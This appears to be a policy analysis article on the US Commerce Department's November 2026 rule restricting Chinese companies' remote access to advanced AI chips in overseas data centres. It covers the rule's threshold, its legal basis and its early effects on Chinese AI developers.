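Prices suggest that smuggling fell well short of demand and that buyers had no other easy way to get chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Tom's Hardware reports that, shortly before the November rule, a rack of Nvidia's B300s that cost about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China, or 4.7 times as much.

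### Washington allows the H200 and Beijing blocks it

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) capped a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it shipped to customers in the United States. It also required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and required an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it left the United States.

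The Institute for Progress argued against such sales. It expected Huawei's output to fall far short of Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's compute instead of replacing Chinese chips. It estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China.

The Chinese government then blocked the chips. According to AI Central, customs agents were told in January to stop H200 imports, and in April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. The two governments had also set incompatible conditions. The US required the chips to stay in China, while China told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad.

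The US administration kept approving shipments anyway, clearing nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. If all of them were as fast as an H200, they would provide almost twice as much compute as all the legal purchases in ChinaTalk's count. In November, Beijing was still withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong.

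China's shortage of chips in 2026 was therefore partly its own government's choice, which makes it weaker evidence that American controls were working. Chinese companies wanted the chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies used abroad.

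### Why renting stayed legal for so long

Since October 2023, US rules had required a licence to export advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rules did not specify whether that covered chips that a Chinese company rented rather than owned. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

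When BIS stopped enforcing the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule in May 2025, it also warned suppliers about data centres that trained models for Chinese companies, but it did not clearly forbid such training. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS called the training a "red flag" for possible use in weapons or military intelligence.

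Further guidance in May 2026 dealt with Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Beijing criticised it, but lawyers considered it mostly a clarification (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). Existing rules already prevented those subsidiaries from freely buying advanced chips. The guidance confirmed that a Chinese company could not get around the controls by buying through a foreign branch, but the company could still rent chips from a data centre it didn't own.

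A serious argument for allowing Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips was that renting could provide leverage if China came to depend on it, a view that Miller's *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* attributes to some analysts. A supplier can cut off a renter but can't take back a chip it has sold. The opposing argument was that Chinese developers were using the rented chips to catch up in the meantime. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies. The companies could have used those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

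Rented chips also matter more for training than their share of China's compute suggests, because many of them are in very large clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they supply a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April it had doubted that Chinese companies could use distant chips for large training runs, because of network delays. The later view is more convincing, because the chips exchange results with others in the same building, so a slow connection to an engineer in Beijing hardly matters.

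Renting was also growing fast. IFP projected that rented capacity would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase of 1.8 million would have been more than the 1.3 million IFP expected China's own factories to add.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. According to the agency's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with the former head of Megaspeed, which drew attention to the Commerce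 Department's weak enforcement of its controls. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang a week after the rule came out.

Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. BIS will decide applications case by case.

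"Knowledge" has a broad meaning here. Suppose a server maker receives an order from a data centre in Japan. The server maker has to ask how the data centre checks its customers and whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knew about a violation unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers a data centre that rents to a non-Chinese company which then trains or supplies models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

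Several other provisions fill in the gaps:

- *Linked data centres.* BIS adds together the capacity at sites that pool their resources, including those with only a digital connection. A company therefore can't avoid the threshold by spreading one cluster across several buildings.
- *Five countries.* Suppliers need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month.
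- *Existing customers.* Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with this much compute have 90 days to get a licence. The deadline is 17 February 2027, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.
- *Recommendation systems.* Chips used only to rank or suggest products and content need no licence under the main provision, provided someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

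The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured abroad. A foundry could previously clear some chips itself by certifying that they fell outside the strictest controls, but BIS has narrowed that option. Finally, the rule formally repeals the Biden administration's worldwide framework, including its unenforced control on model weights.

### What a company can still do below the threshold

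An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit is about 333 chips for Nvidia's newer B200 and about 222 for the B300. The Biden rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much.

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running for 90 days supply:

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

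| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, pretraining only | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | about 1 year |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ | more than 10 years |
| Grok 4, outside estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | more than 50 years |

The limit rules out a current frontier run at any one data centre but still allows useful smaller runs. DeepSeek could have repeated the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, which took 147,000 chip-hours, in about eight days. Repeating the much larger reinforcement learning run for Reflection's Beam would take more than three and a half years on 216 GB300s, the three full racks that fit under the limit.

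A company could also rent just under the limit from many unconnected data centres. It couldn't easily combine them for one large run, because low-communication training would connect the sites digitally and might well make them "linked". But it could run separate experiments at each site without connecting them, and experiments take up most of a developer's research compute. BIS might or might not treat 50 small rentals by the same company as one, depending on how it interprets the clause.

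Because the threshold is fixed, it will allow more capable models to be trained as software improves. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, by late 2027 these 758 chips could train in 90 days a model that would take 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, more than twice V4-Pro's pretraining compute.

### The disputed legal basis

Export law covers goods, software and technology, and renting out computing time doesn't obviously send any of them to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud services but that Congress has not passed. Critics can argue that BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had that power.

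BIS answers that it is regulating the chips, which remain under US jurisdiction after export. When a data centre starts using them for a prohibited purpose, BIS counts the change as a "transfer", which it already controls. This reasoning is strongest for new shipments, where a licence covers an actual export, and weaker for a data centre that bought its chips years ago and wants to keep serving the same customer. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a data centre would break by continuing without a licence.

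BIS also now maintains that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the compute, and it asks companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review is openly sarcastic about the claim. The claim also fits poorly with the May 2025 guidance, which called the training of Chinese models only a warning sign. There would have been little point in saying that if much of this training already required a licence.

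### How much compute the rule could withhold

The rented chips are concentrated in a few places, which should make enforcement easier. Epoch AI tracks large data centres, and ChinaTalk calculates that about 94% of the compute at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three sites in Johor, Malaysia. BIS can watch three large sites fairly closely, which is harder to do with the dozens of vendors and front companies involved in smuggling.

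The November 2026 rule's exemption for recommendation systems could cover a lot of compute, because the operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from one company with a popular short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Chris McGuire, a former US official, warned that a broad reading of the exemption would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through." The rule also doesn't cover chips inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent them in Virginia. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

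ChinaTalk modelled how much the rule would delay China in reaching a given amount of frontier compute. In its model, each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop about half of that compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

The delay in capability would probably be shorter than this delay in compute. IFP expected China's total compute to grow about 1.9-fold in 2027. If frontier compute grew at the same pace, a six-month delay would leave developers with 28% less than they would otherwise have had. Software progress that cut compute needs threefold a year would make up for this in three and a half months, and progress of tenfold a year would do so in about seven weeks. American developers would benefit from the same software, so the rule could still widen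 their lead.

Even complete enforcement wouldn't shrink China's compute for long. IFP projected that China would have access to 8.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented ones. Without the rented chips, it would have 6 million, more than the 4.6 million IFP expected for the end of 2026.

### The first weeks

Suppliers were the first to react, some before the rule existed. Nvidia had told cloud companies that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

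The Straits Times reported that by 25 November at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun pausing chip shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

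The large Chinese companies then warned investors. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access could make a future Hunyuan model take longer to develop, adding, "It sets everyone back in China." A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Alibaba was still assessing the effects, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). Executives have legal reasons to warn investors about possible losses, so these statements are better evidence of what the companies fear than of what has happened.

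NTV's *Çinli teknoloji devleri bütçelerini Nvidia yerine yerli çiplere kaydırıyor* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, and that Tencent was considering moving half of its budget. The companies will decide the final amounts once they know how strictly Washington enforces the November 2026 rule. Chinese factories may not be able to fill these orders soon, since SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the newest chips.

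Smaller developers have fewer alternatives. Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, which people had expected that month. One source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. VOA describes both reports, which rely on anonymous sources.

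### Why it is too early to measure the effect

American companies were making distillation harder at the same time. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI disrupted another attempt, which it linked to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's design.

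Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that less access to American models' answers hurts post-training, so it should slow updates to existing models first. Less rented compute, he said, hurts the long pretraining runs behind new flagship models, which take longer to appear.

By that reasoning, the rule probably did not cause the original delay to GLM-5.5, though it could still lengthen it. A model due in November should have finished pretraining before the rule took effect, and existing data centres could keep operating while their operators sought licences. Nvidia's earlier limits on rentals, the crackdown on distillation or technical problems could each explain the delay better.

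Benchmark scores can't separate the causes yet either. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. But K3.1 Pro came out before the rule, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index, which lowered Chinese models' relative scores. The same article reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, which is a more direct sign of the rule's effect because Chinese companies had been competing to rent their chips.

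Stockpiles will soften the rule's effect in the first year. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably hold large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips. Beijing could also let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which would replace more than half of the compute that IFP expected Chinese companies to be renting at the end of 2026. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have smaller reserves and need new models to attract investors, so a shortage should show up in their releases first.

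By 4 December the rule had been in force for about two weeks. BIS had until February to decide which data centres could continue, and a flagship model whose pretraining started after that would probably not appear before the summer of 2027.
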